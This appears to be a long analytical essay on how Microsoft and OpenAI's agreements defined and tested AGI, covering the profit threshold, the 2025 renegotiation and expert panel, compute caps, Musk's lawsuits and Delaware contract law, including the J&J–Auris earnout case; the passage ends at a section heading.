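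Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does nearly every office job better than the people who hold it, and the directors keep it off the market because they think it is dangerous. It earns nothing, so it is not AGI under a test of profit earned. The result is less clear under a test of the ability to earn profit. A forecaster could estimate what the system would earn if OpenAI sold it, and it might then pass easily. Or the forecaster could count only the sales OpenAI plans to make, which are zero. Under that approach, the more dangerous the directors thought a system was, the less likely it would be to count as AGI.

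OpenAI could also use such a system only internally, to design better models. The system would then have no customers, even though it might be the most valuable thing OpenAI owned.

A capable system can lose money on the open market too. When The Information first described the test, OpenAI was operating at a loss and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Windows Central reported that OpenAI's losses before then could reach $44 billion. A company may sell below cost for years to win customers, and those losses result from its strategy rather than the limits of its technology.

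Competition can have the same effect permanently. Suppose three companies release equally good systems in the same year, each able to do $1 trillion worth of office work annually. Customers can switch between them, so prices fall until they barely cover the cost of computing. The customers keep most of the benefit, and none of the companies comes close to making $100 billion. A company that had built the only such system could have charged far more and passed the test within a year or two. The profit test therefore partly measures how far ahead of its competitors a company is.

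The opposite mistake would be to count a narrow product as AGI. A program that only answers telephone calls for banks and insurers might make a profit of $5 billion a year. After 20 years it would have earned $100 billion, although it could not draft a contract or plan a delivery route. If a system had to meet both the 2023 test and the charter's definition, the program would fail, because it does not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If the 2023 test was enough by itself, the board could have declared sufficient AGI based on the program's profits.

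Requiring both conditions would therefore have prevented a narrow product from counting as AGI, but a capable system that earns no money would still have failed, because adding a condition cannot let more systems pass.

Profit and ability are still connected. A system that outperformed people at most paid work would probably be worth far more than $100 billion to a company with no equal competitor. But a system could generate that sum while doing only a small part of the work in the charter's definition, because $100 billion is a tiny fraction of what the world's employers pay in wages in a year.

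### What the test protected

The criticism that Microsoft and OpenAI confused money with intelligence probably misunderstands the test's purpose. In January 2023 Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, and under the 2019 terms OpenAI's board could decide at any time that the company had reached AGI. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Landymore summarises, some Microsoft executives had never wanted this clause, which they thought "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft accepted it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI.

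The profit figure gave Microsoft some protection. The threshold was the most that OpenAI could ever owe its early investors, and "sufficient" may have meant that a system could earn enough to pay them in full. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would explain why the companies chose about $100 billion, which is otherwise an odd measure of intelligence. Nadella's testimony is consistent with this reading. When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that Molo should also write "zero" or "negative", and said Microsoft had committed scarce computing resources on top of the $13 billion.

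The test did not fully protect Microsoft, though. Under the reported terms, Microsoft could have lost its exclusive rights because of a forecast of profits that might never have followed. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and saying goodbye, but in that scenario the investors at least receive their money.

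The companies could have closed the gap by waiting until OpenAI had actually paid the investors, but OpenAI presumably did not want to wait that long. Microsoft may have accepted a forecast in exchange for the right to approve the method, although none of the accounts explains how the two sides arrived at these terms. Thurrott argues that the companies could also have tied the partnership openly to profits and left AGI out of it.

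The high threshold also protected Microsoft. In 2019, Hood had doubted that such a high profit cap restrained investors at all. In 2023, the cap on investors' returns also became the threshold for AGI, and it was so high that OpenAI would find it very hard to reach.

This arrangement disadvantaged the nonprofit. Schizer testified that the nonprofit's target was $6.08 billion, or 2.2 percent of the $275 billion. Beyond that, it would receive only what remained after OpenAI had paid everyone's target, and the annual increases for investors would reduce that remainder. If the AGI threshold rose with the targets, each increase would have delayed both the nonprofit's larger share of the profits and its board's ability to free the technology from Microsoft's exclusive rights.

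Contracts often protect investors, but OpenAI did not publicly describe the clause as investor protection. In November 2023, the description of the board's role on its website mentioned no sum of money. The profit test was already ten months old, and The Information did not report it for another year.

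## The dispute of 2025 and the independent expert panel

In 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI each needed something from the other. OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit business into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's approval. Landymore reported that OpenAI could lose $20 billion in funding if the change fell through. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (Field, 2025) put the possible loss at $10 billion if OpenAI missed a year-end deadline. Microsoft had built products such as Copilot on OpenAI's models and wanted to be sure of getting the next ones, but OpenAI's board could take that certainty away by declaring AGI.

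### The threat to declare AGI

*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, Wall Street Journal, June 2025) reported that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. They had discussed basing the declaration on an AI coding agent, a program that writes and tests software largely by itself, once it was better than an advanced human programmer.

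Programming is one occupation, whereas the charter's definition covers most economically valuable work. OpenAI could have argued that an agent able to write any software can automate much other office work by writing programs to do it. Those programs still would not wire a house or calm a frightened patient. But according to Jin, the contract required only that the board declare AGI in good faith, so the board might not have needed a very good argument.

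Good faith mainly requires honesty, so directors who sincerely believed that a coding agent was AGI could meet the requirement even if most AI researchers disagreed. Microsoft could sue, as Jin noted, but it might have to show more than that the agent was bad at accounting. It might also have to show that the directors did not believe their own declaration or had no honest basis for it.

Nadella publicly attacked the idea of such a declaration. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. A benchmark is a standard test, and a developer hacks one by raising the score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure. The remark surprised some OpenAI officials, because Altman had once described Nadella as an "AGI believer".

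Nadella preferred a different benchmark, "the world growing at 10 percent" (Tangermann, *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*). Such growth would be strong evidence that AI had changed the economy, and OpenAI could not meet the benchmark just by declaring that it had. But it would not have worked as a contractual trigger, because statisticians would report the growth long after it happened, and nobody could tell how much of it came from OpenAI's systems and how much from Google's. Nadella also had a financial reason to set the bar high, as Altman did to say that AGI was near.

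Even if the clause was unenforceable, as some Microsoft executives had believed since 2019, Microsoft had reason to be fighting hard to get rid of it, because a declaration could hurt the company even if a court eventually rejected it. During a long lawsuit, Microsoft's customers would not know whether its products would include OpenAI's next model, and OpenAI might withhold that model while the case continued. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's power to decide alone as a possible source of leverage, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

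OpenAI would have taken a large risk by carrying out the threat. It still sold its models through Azure, and Microsoft could have responded by refusing to approve the restructuring. OpenAI therefore probably had more to gain from bargaining the clause away than from invoking it.

Microsoft wanted to remove the clause or, failing that, to secure exclusive access to OpenAI's technology even after AGI. OpenAI wanted to reduce the 20 percent of revenue it paid Microsoft. The talks became bitter enough that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint.

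The Decoder described one compromise under discussion, replacing AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence". This would have delayed the trigger and so protected Microsoft for longer, but it would not have made the trigger any easier to recognise. Journalists disagreed on what the word meant even in their same-day coverage of Microsoft's announcement of a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described both AGI and superintelligence as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across many disciplines. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) treated superintelligence as a more ambitious goal than AGI. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, described systems that might be wiser than all of humanity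 combined. Replacing the word would hardly have changed the contract under Axios' description, but under Goldman and Kahn's the trigger might never have come.

### The unpublished Five Levels paper

In June 2025 Wired reported on an unreleased paper by OpenAI researchers, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that could have made a declaration of AGI harder to defend. On the paper's five-step scale, a Level 1 system uses language fluently and can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system can do more advanced tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The version Wired saw, dated September 2024, put many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and described some as approaching Level 2.

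In July 2024, Bloomberg had reported on a five-step scale at OpenAI, presumably an earlier form of the same work. The first step was chatbots, the second was "reasoners" that solve problems about as well as educated people, and the third was "agents" that take actions for a user. The fourth was systems that help to invent things, and the fifth was systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

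The paper gave no single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term is too vague and too binary and that a range of abilities describes progress better. So the board could not have used it to decide which level counted as AGI, and a declaration could not have directly contradicted it.

The scale could still have caused trouble for the board if OpenAI had published it and then, a year later, declared AGI because of a coding agent. Microsoft's lawyers would have asked which level the agent had reached and, if the answer was Level 3, why that counted as AGI when the scale had two higher levels. They could also have tested the agent on tasks outside programming and argued that it belonged at Level 1 for most of them. Such questions matter under a good-faith standard because they bear on whether the directors believed what they announced. Outside researchers could have used the published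 scale to rate the agent themselves, and OpenAI would have had to explain any disagreement.

Keeping the Five Levels paper private would not have removed this problem entirely, because a lawsuit over AGI could have made the paper public. The lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI later made many internal emails and drafts public.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told Wired it was inaccurate to suggest that the company had held the paper back because of Microsoft. She called the five levels an early attempt to classify stages and terminology, and said OpenAI was now concentrating on empirical, reproducible ways to measure progress. Some of Wired's unnamed sources recalled colleagues mentioning the Microsoft partnership as a reason to wait, while another said the paper did not meet OpenAI's technical standards. Both explanations could be true, since a company has less reason to finish a flawed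 paper if publishing it might weaken its negotiating position.

### The agreement of 28 October 2025

According to Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI*, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025. They signed a binding agreement the following month. They did not publish the agreement, but both posted the same summary of its terms. The table shows what would have happened to each main term.

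| Term | If the panel verified AGI | If it never did |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Continues through 2032, including models built after AGI | Continues through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Ends | No separate end date announced |
| Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API | Ends | No end date announced |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Ends | No end date announced |
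| Microsoft's access to research IP | Ends | Continues through 2030 |
| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI itself | Continues | Continues |
| OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services | No change announced | No change announced |
| Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent | No change announced | No change announced |

The agreement also contained terms unrelated to AGI. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match a competitor's offer whenever OpenAI wanted more computing. OpenAI could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud, and Microsoft's licence no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

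The first row of the table probably mattered more to Microsoft than the panel, which received most of the press coverage. Before October, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models. Under the new agreement, Microsoft would keep the right to use them "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase the companies did not explain. If the panel had verified AGI in January 2027, Microsoft could have used OpenAI's new models in its own products for six more years. But it would no longer have been the only licensee, so Amazon or Google might have sold the same models to the same customers.

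Fixed dates also reduced the stakes. In this example, Microsoft's access to research IP would have ended four years early. If the panel had verified AGI in December 2030 instead, that access would have ended within weeks anyway. The longer OpenAI waited to declare AGI, the less research access Microsoft stood to lose, and the less reason either company had to fight over it.

Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI meant that it would no longer bear the full loss if AGI ended its revenue share. OpenAI would keep the payments of roughly $4 billion a year, and Microsoft's part of that saving, ignoring tax, would be worth about $1.1 billion. Microsoft's net loss would therefore be about $2.9 billion a year.

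The size of Microsoft's stake was a result of the bargaining. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reportedly offered 33 percent, and Microsoft had indicated it would accept about 35 percent. According to OpenAI's announcement, the stake was 32.5 percent before recent funding rounds diluted it to 27 percent. If these figures use the same basis, OpenAI gave up slightly less than it had offered, while Microsoft gained the most on AGI.

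OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare AGI, because its revenue share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI, and the companies announced no other end date. They agreed to spread the payments over a longer period, but the announcement leaves unclear whether OpenAI would still owe the postponed payments after verification. If so, verification would only free OpenAI from sharing the revenue it earned afterwards.

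### Research IP and the model OpenAI keeps to itself

The companies defined research IP as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, including, for example, models intended only for internal use or research. They excluded a model's architecture (its basic design), its weights (the numbers it learns in training), the code that runs it or adapts it to a new task, and technology for data centres. Microsoft kept its rights to all the excluded items.

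The announcement suggests that Microsoft's rights to weights and architecture do not expire when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, because that deadline applies to research IP, which generally excludes them. The wording confused careful readers, and Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, reported that these rights would expire then.

Microsoft's licence covers models built after AGI, with an exception for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that outperforms people at most work and uses it only to design better models. If OpenAI declares AGI and the panel agrees, Microsoft loses access to the system that day because it counts as research IP. If OpenAI instead sells the same system to the public, Microsoft can presumably use it through 2032. OpenAI's choice of whether to release a model could therefore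 determine how much Microsoft loses. The announcement does not explain what happens to a model that OpenAI uses internally for a year and then puts on sale.

### One sentence about the panel

The announcement describes the panel's task in a single sentence: once OpenAI declares AGI, "that declaration will now be verified by an independent expert panel". Field asked OpenAI how the companies would choose the experts, and OpenAI declined to give further details.

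The companies had a definition for the panel to use. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they published neither. The definition might have been the charter's, a version of the 2023 profit test, or something new. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* concluded that AGI had become a formal, technical milestone that requires a system to think across domains and learn independently, but neither requirement appears in anything the companies announced.

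Small differences in that definition would have mattered. In Fortune's paraphrase of OpenAI's public definition, a system need only equal humans at cognitive tasks. A system that matched but did not outperform people at office work could therefore meet that definition and still fail the charter's test.

The panel's membership was the most obvious unknown. Calling the panel "independent" did not specify how its members would be chosen or which ties to AI companies would disqualify them. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to judge them, and many of those people work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for research funding. If each company chose one expert and those two chose a third, the third would probably decide any disputed case. If the companies had to agree on every member, either could delay the panel by rejecting candidates.

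The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complains that the companies with the most at stake would make the decision. This seems partly unfair, since two companies with opposed interests can watch each other, and private judges picked by both sides settle many commercial disputes. The complaint is stronger on behalf of the public, because if OpenAI and Microsoft had found it convenient to agree that a system was or was not AGI, nobody outside could have objected.

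It is also unclear what "verifying" a declaration would have meant. The panel might have run its own tests and decided whether the system was AGI. Or it might only have checked that the board had reasonable grounds, which would have left most of the judgment with OpenAI. The result could also depend on the standard of proof. Suppose the experts think there is a 60 percent chance that a system outperforms humans at most valuable work. They would verify the declaration if OpenAI only had to show that AGI was more likely than not, but reject it if OpenAI had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

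The experts would have needed access to the system to reach even that level of confidence. A few weeks with the public version might show what it can do for an ordinary customer, but not how often it fails over months of unsupervised work or how much help OpenAI's engineers give it. To examine the system properly, they would need the internal test results, the right to question staff, and perhaps a large amount of free computing time. If OpenAI could choose what to show the panel, the experts would depend on management much as the board had.

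A panel that took six months to decide would have cost OpenAI about $2 billion in revenue share, unless its decision applied from the date of the declaration. Without a deadline, Microsoft would have benefited from every request for another test. The announcement also does not mention appeals, or how soon OpenAI could try again after a rejection. OpenAI releases new models every few months, so it might have declared AGI repeatedly until a panel agreed.

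The announced procedure would begin only if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft apparently could not ask the experts to examine a system, and the experts could not begin on their own. The panel could therefore have stopped OpenAI from claiming AGI too early, which was what Microsoft feared, but it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it.

### What Microsoft told its investors

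Listed companies in the United States must report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, and they sometimes attach the full text of a contract. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025) attaches only a press release on quarterly results, a presentation for investors and a copy of the blog post about OpenAI. The copy contains the same terms and the same single sentence about the panel.

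Microsoft also "furnished" the blog post to the SEC and stated that it should not count as "filed". This avoided liability under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, which covers misleading statements in filed documents. Companies commonly furnish press releases, and the choice does not suggest that anything in the post was false. But the form gave investors no more information about how the panel worked than the company's website did.

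The next quarterly report added little. Its note on the OpenAI investment mentions the new agreement in one sentence, as something that "extends this partnership", and explains how Microsoft accounted for its shares, but doesn't mention AGI or a panel. The note records that Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of 2025. The investment had also produced a net gain of $10 billion in a single quarter, mostly because the restructuring changed the value of Microsoft's stake.

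### A number for Microsoft's own models

The partnership also restricted Microsoft's own research. Under the earlier contract, Microsoft had agreed not to develop AGI itself, a promise that Jin reports would have lasted until 2030. It continued to build smaller language models and programs for images and voice. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI unit, told Goldman and Kahn that the contract also capped the size of the models the company could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," he said.

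The October agreement lifted the general ban and let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds" only if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI described these thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

A compute threshold limits how much calculation can go into training a model. Developers usually count this in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A cluster of chips that performs a billion billion operations a second would complete about 10 million billion billion in four months. A cluster half as fast would need eight months to reach the same total. A cap on the total would treat both projects alike, but a cap on speed could forbid the faster cluster while allowing the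 slower one. Goldman and Kahn describe the earlier cap in terms of operations per second, but also as a rough measure of the cumulative total, so it is uncertain whether Microsoft had accepted a limit on speed or on the total. The October wording is no clearer on this point, since it compares the thresholds to the "size of systems".

Reporters also disagreed about whether the new threshold was a maximum or a minimum. Field understood it as a limit on the computing Microsoft could use, while Edwards wrote that Microsoft's models must exceed it. Field's reading is much more plausible, because OpenAI had little reason to require a competitor using its methods to build an even larger model. A maximum would also continue the arrangement Suleyman described, with a higher limit.

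According to the announcement, the threshold would have disappeared when OpenAI "declared" AGI, whereas the revenue share ended only when the panel had "verified" it. Taken literally, this wording would have let Microsoft train models of any size with OpenAI's methods while the experts were still deliberating. OpenAI therefore had a modest reason not to declare AGI too early, since it would have given up some protection against a powerful competitor before it knew whether it would gain anything in return.

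The companies limited Microsoft's models with a number and defined AGI in words because the two provisions served different purposes. The cap restricted what Microsoft could do, and Microsoft could check in advance whether it was complying. Its engineers know how many chips they plan to use and for how long, and the data centre's records can be checked if OpenAI later has doubts. The AGI clause depended on what a finished system could do. The companies could not have determined from any quantity in those records whether the system outperformed people at most work.

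Nobody knew how much computing AGI would take, so the companies could not have replaced its definition with a number of operations. If the number had been too low, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights by training a large but mediocre model. If it had been too high, a more efficient training method could have produced AGI without reaching it. The cap on Microsoft could have been wrong in the same ways, but this mattered less because a cap that was a little too low would delay one of Microsoft's projects, and the companies could negotiate a new one.

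The Reuters column criticises the AGI clause for being neither concrete nor easy to observe, a point it credits to researchers at Google in 2023. The cap was more concrete and easier to observe, but it still used some vague language. It applied only if Microsoft was using OpenAI's intellectual property and trying to develop AGI. Microsoft's researchers had access to OpenAI's confidential methods, so it would be hard to prove that an idea in a new Microsoft model did not come from those methods. Even with an exact count of operations, the companies could therefore have disagreed about where an idea came from or whether the model was an attempt at AGI.

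## How courts handle disputed claims of AGI and other technical milestones

Nearly a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, Musk (2024), in *Complaint*, asked the San Francisco Superior Court for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and therefore falls outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secretive OpenAI project that he knew about from a Reuters report, and on other language models that OpenAI was developing. These requests are items B and C in his prayer for relief, the list of orders that a plaintiff wants from a court.

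Microsoft had already built GPT-4 into its Office software, so if Musk had won, it could have lost the right to use a model it was selling to customers. But Musk had not signed the licence between OpenAI and Microsoft. He relied on a separate "Founding Agreement" he said he had made with Altman and Brockman, under which OpenAI would develop AGI for humanity and share its technology openly. His complaint acknowledged that OpenAI's board was supposed to decide when AGI had arrived under the licence, but he wanted a judge to decide instead.

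### The evidence about GPT-4

Musk's evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It also scored 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. Musk also cited Microsoft scientists who saw GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI and found its results in mathematics, medicine, law and other fields "strikingly close to human-level performance".

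The complaint contains two definitions of AGI, and this evidence better supports the claim that GPT-4 met the easier one. Musk first describes AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human, and GPT-4 arguably met that definition. He later quotes OpenAI's website, which used the charter's test of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Exam results are weaker evidence for that test, because an exam samples what a lawyer knows, while clients pay lawyers to handle a case for months and to notice what nobody asked them about. Musk also claimed only that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, which could be far fewer than most. The scientists' description of GPT-4 as an incomplete version of AGI hurt his case about as much as it helped, since an incomplete version may not be AGI.

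Google DeepMind researchers had published a scale that would have been just as awkward in court. According to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*, they placed ChatGPT and its main competitors at Level 1, "Emerging" AGI, where Level 5 systems outperform every human. Musk could have cited the label as evidence that ChatGPT was already AGI, and OpenAI could have cited the low ranking as evidence that it was not.

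In its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed on 6 March, OpenAI repeated Musk's description of AGI and denied the claim with the parenthetical "(when it does not)". It offered no technical evidence at that stage. It argued that the Founding Agreement was a fiction, that Musk wanted OpenAI's success for his own AI company, and that the orders he sought would require a court to supervise OpenAI long after the judgment.

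Three weeks later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit and, if any of it survived, to strike the requests for rulings on its technology. According to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, OpenAI argued that courts decide actual controversies, and that Musk wanted a ruling on Q*, an unfinished technology, without knowing what it was.

Musk replied that if a court could not review a technology while it was in development, OpenAI would always describe it as in development. He had made a similar point about the board in his complaint. He alleged that Altman and Microsoft had chosen the new directors after the crisis of November 2023, and that these "captured, conflicted, and compliant" directors had every reason never to find that AGI had arrived, because that finding would cut off Microsoft's access to the technology.

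A judge could hardly assess a system that the plaintiff knew only from a news report. But OpenAI controlled when a project stopped being "in development", so its argument would have let it postpone any review for as long as it liked.

Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs OpenAI suit designated as complex in win for OpenAI* reported that the case went to Ethan Schulman, a judge who specialised in complex litigation, over Musk's objection that his claims were fairly simple. Musk withdrew the suit, so Schulman never decided whether a court could rule on AGI.

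### A trial about broken promises

Musk filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In its answer, OpenAI called GPT-4 a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that GPT-4 was not yet AGI. The company also described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. The definition that Microsoft signed does not include the "generally smarter than humans" condition.

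By the time of the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk argued that OpenAI had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business that made its leaders rich, and that Microsoft had helped. The jury could have decided these claims without knowing what AGI was. The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors "this isn't a technical case". She also barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

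The nine jurors deliberated for about two hours on 18 May and found that Musk had sued too late. They served only as advisers, because the judge makes the final decision in claims of this kind. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict the same day and dismissed the claims. Under the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors had to stop once they found a claim late. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) noted.

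No judge or jury in either suit decided what AGI is or whether OpenAI had built it.

The deadlines might not have barred Musk's 2024 claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and Musk could not sue over harm before those dates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a claim that it had wrongly licensed that model to Microsoft might have been in time, but Musk would have had to prove that the model was AGI.

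Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Because his antitrust claims were still pending, he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He requested one on 19 May. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account that follows the case to 10 August 2026, reports that she had not ruled and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did bring an appeal that summer, but in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets.

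The antitrust claims cover Microsoft's exclusive licence, among other arrangements. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about them, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and has appointed a mediator. If they reach trial, the court will ask whether the licence harmed competitors, a question that does not depend on whether any model was AGI.

### When a contract leaves the decision to one side

A lawsuit between Microsoft and OpenAI would have been quite different, because both had signed the contract. The 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit at Musk's trial, but Lopatto and Field, who reported on it, quoted only its definition of AGI and did not mention which law governs the agreement. Delaware law serves here as an illustration because OpenAI's main companies are registered in Delaware and the state's courts hear many disputes between large businesses. The agreement may name another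 state's law, in which case some of the rules would differ.

A court would start with the contract's wording. If the licence ends "when OpenAI attains AGI", and the board merely announces the date, one side would have to prove that OpenAI had attained it. A judge would hear computer scientists from both companies and decide whether the system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If the licence instead ends "when the board determines in good faith that OpenAI has attained AGI", the judge would mainly examine whether the directors acted in good faith, and their decision could be valid even if they were wrong about the system.

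The Delaware Supreme Court applied a clause of the second kind in 2013, in DV Realty Advisors v. Policemen's Annuity. Investors in a property fund could remove its manager if they determined in good faith that this was necessary for the fund. They did so after the manager repeatedly delivered audited accounts late. The court upheld the removal because the decision was not "so far beyond the bounds of reasonable judgment" that only bad faith could explain it. It did not ask whether it would have removed the manager itself.

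When a contract lets one side make a decision but sets no standard for making it, Delaware courts may apply the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every contract. *Tips From Del. Decision Nixing Major Earnout Damages Award* (Crofton, Croke and Lin, 2026) describes the covenant as a narrow doctrine that lets a court add a term where a gap threatens what the parties reasonably expected when they signed. Courts have used it to require a party with discretion to act reasonably as well as honestly. Wording such as "in its sole discretion" can leave courts little room to apply it.

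The difference between honesty and reasonableness matters when directors are sincere but careless. Suppose OpenAI's board watched a one-hour demonstration of a coding agent and sincerely declared AGI that afternoon. The board would have a fair chance under a test of honest belief, although Microsoft could argue that nobody honestly reaches such a conclusion in an hour. It would probably lose under a test of reasonableness, because it never checked how the agent performed outside programming.

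If the contract required only good faith, as Jin reported, a court would have given the board wide latitude, because economists could defend several ways of counting "most economically valuable work".

### When a contract leaves the decision to an outsider

Companies that do not trust each other to settle a question often appoint an outsider. In an expert determination, they agree to accept a specialist's answer to a defined question. For example, an accountant may value a business's inventory on the day of its sale when the price depends on that figure. In an arbitration, the companies submit a dispute to one or more private judges, who can usually decide everything a court could, including who broke the contract and how much they owe.

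| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A defined question, usually one of fact | Usually the whole dispute, including law and damages |
| Procedure | The expert investigates, often without a hearing | Both sides present evidence and argue, much as in court |
| Meaning of disputed contract terms | Usually for a court | Usually for the arbitrators |
| Grounds for challenge | Answering the wrong question, fraud or bad faith, plus any grounds in the contract | Fraud, bias, serious unfairness or exceeding the arbitrators' powers |

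An expert can work quickly because the question is narrow. The accountant may count the stock, look at the invoices and send both companies a short letter stating the number. Unless the contract requires more, the companies may have no right to question witnesses or see the reasons. That is acceptable for valuing a warehouse of shoes, but it would be less so for a dispute about AGI, because the losing side would want to know how the experts reached their decision.

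Arbitration gives the losing side a fuller hearing but little chance to appeal. The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award for corruption or fraud, evident bias, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or arbitrators exceeding their powers. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough. The winner can have a court turn the award into a judgment and enforce it.

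Courts also review an expert's answer lightly, but they decide more of the surrounding dispute themselves. In Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa (2018), a contract had appointed an accounting firm to act "as an expert and not as an arbitrator". Delaware's Court of Chancery held that the firm could answer the accounting questions, but that only the court could use evidence about the negotiations to decide what the contract meant.

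This division would cause trouble with AGI. Experts would determine what a system can do, but even when everyone agrees on that, the interpretation of "most" in the contract can settle the result.

### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robot

Courts do decide expensive disputes about technology that is still in development, including a recent one about a surgical robot. In April 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a surgical robotics start-up, for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion more if its robots reached certain milestones. This arrangement, called an earnout, lets a buyer and a seller agree on a price even when they disagree about the future. About 41 percent of the possible $5.75 billion depended on the milestones.

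Some milestones depended on sales, but most of the dispute concerned clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for particular uses of two robots, iPlatform and Monarch. For the first iPlatform milestone, the contract specified 510(k) clearance, a route for devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then changed the route it required for some surgical robots. According to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026), the robots met none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued.

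J&J had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" rather than the robots' success, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Clarifies Implied Covenant of Good Faith and Fair Dealing* (2026) explains. The contract measured these efforts against the way J&J treated its own priority devices, but it also left J&J some discretion over how to carry them out. Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* identifies this combination as central to the case. J&J could make business decisions that slowed a robot down, provided that it would have made similar decisions about an important product of its own.

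The evidence therefore largely concerned J&J's conduct. J&J already had a surgical robot project, Verb. Vice Chancellor Lori Will, the trial judge, found that J&J had set iPlatform against Verb in an internal contest and later combined the two, when it should have been working towards the milestones. She could compare this with how J&J handled other important devices. She also found that J&J had committed fraud before the sale, through statements that led Auris to accept part of the price as an earnout.

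Will heard the case over ten days in January 2024 and wrote a 145-page opinion, according to *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson et al* by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders. In September 2024 she awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, attributes $300 million of this to the first milestone.

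The first milestone was the weak part of the award. After the FDA closed the 510(k) route to iPlatform, J&J could have applied through De Novo, a route for new types of device. The contract did not mention De Novo for that milestone, so Will relied on the implied covenant to find that J&J should have tried it. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. The justices would not use an implied promise to replace a route that the parties had written into the contract.

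They upheld most of the rest, including the fraud finding, which Bass, Berry & Sims' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Extracontractual Fraud Claim in Earnout Dispute* discusses. Two weeks later the trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, a figure the two sides had agreed on. Selendy Gay (2026), another of the winning law firms, calls it the largest earnout award in Delaware's history.

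### Why a judge could decide the robot case

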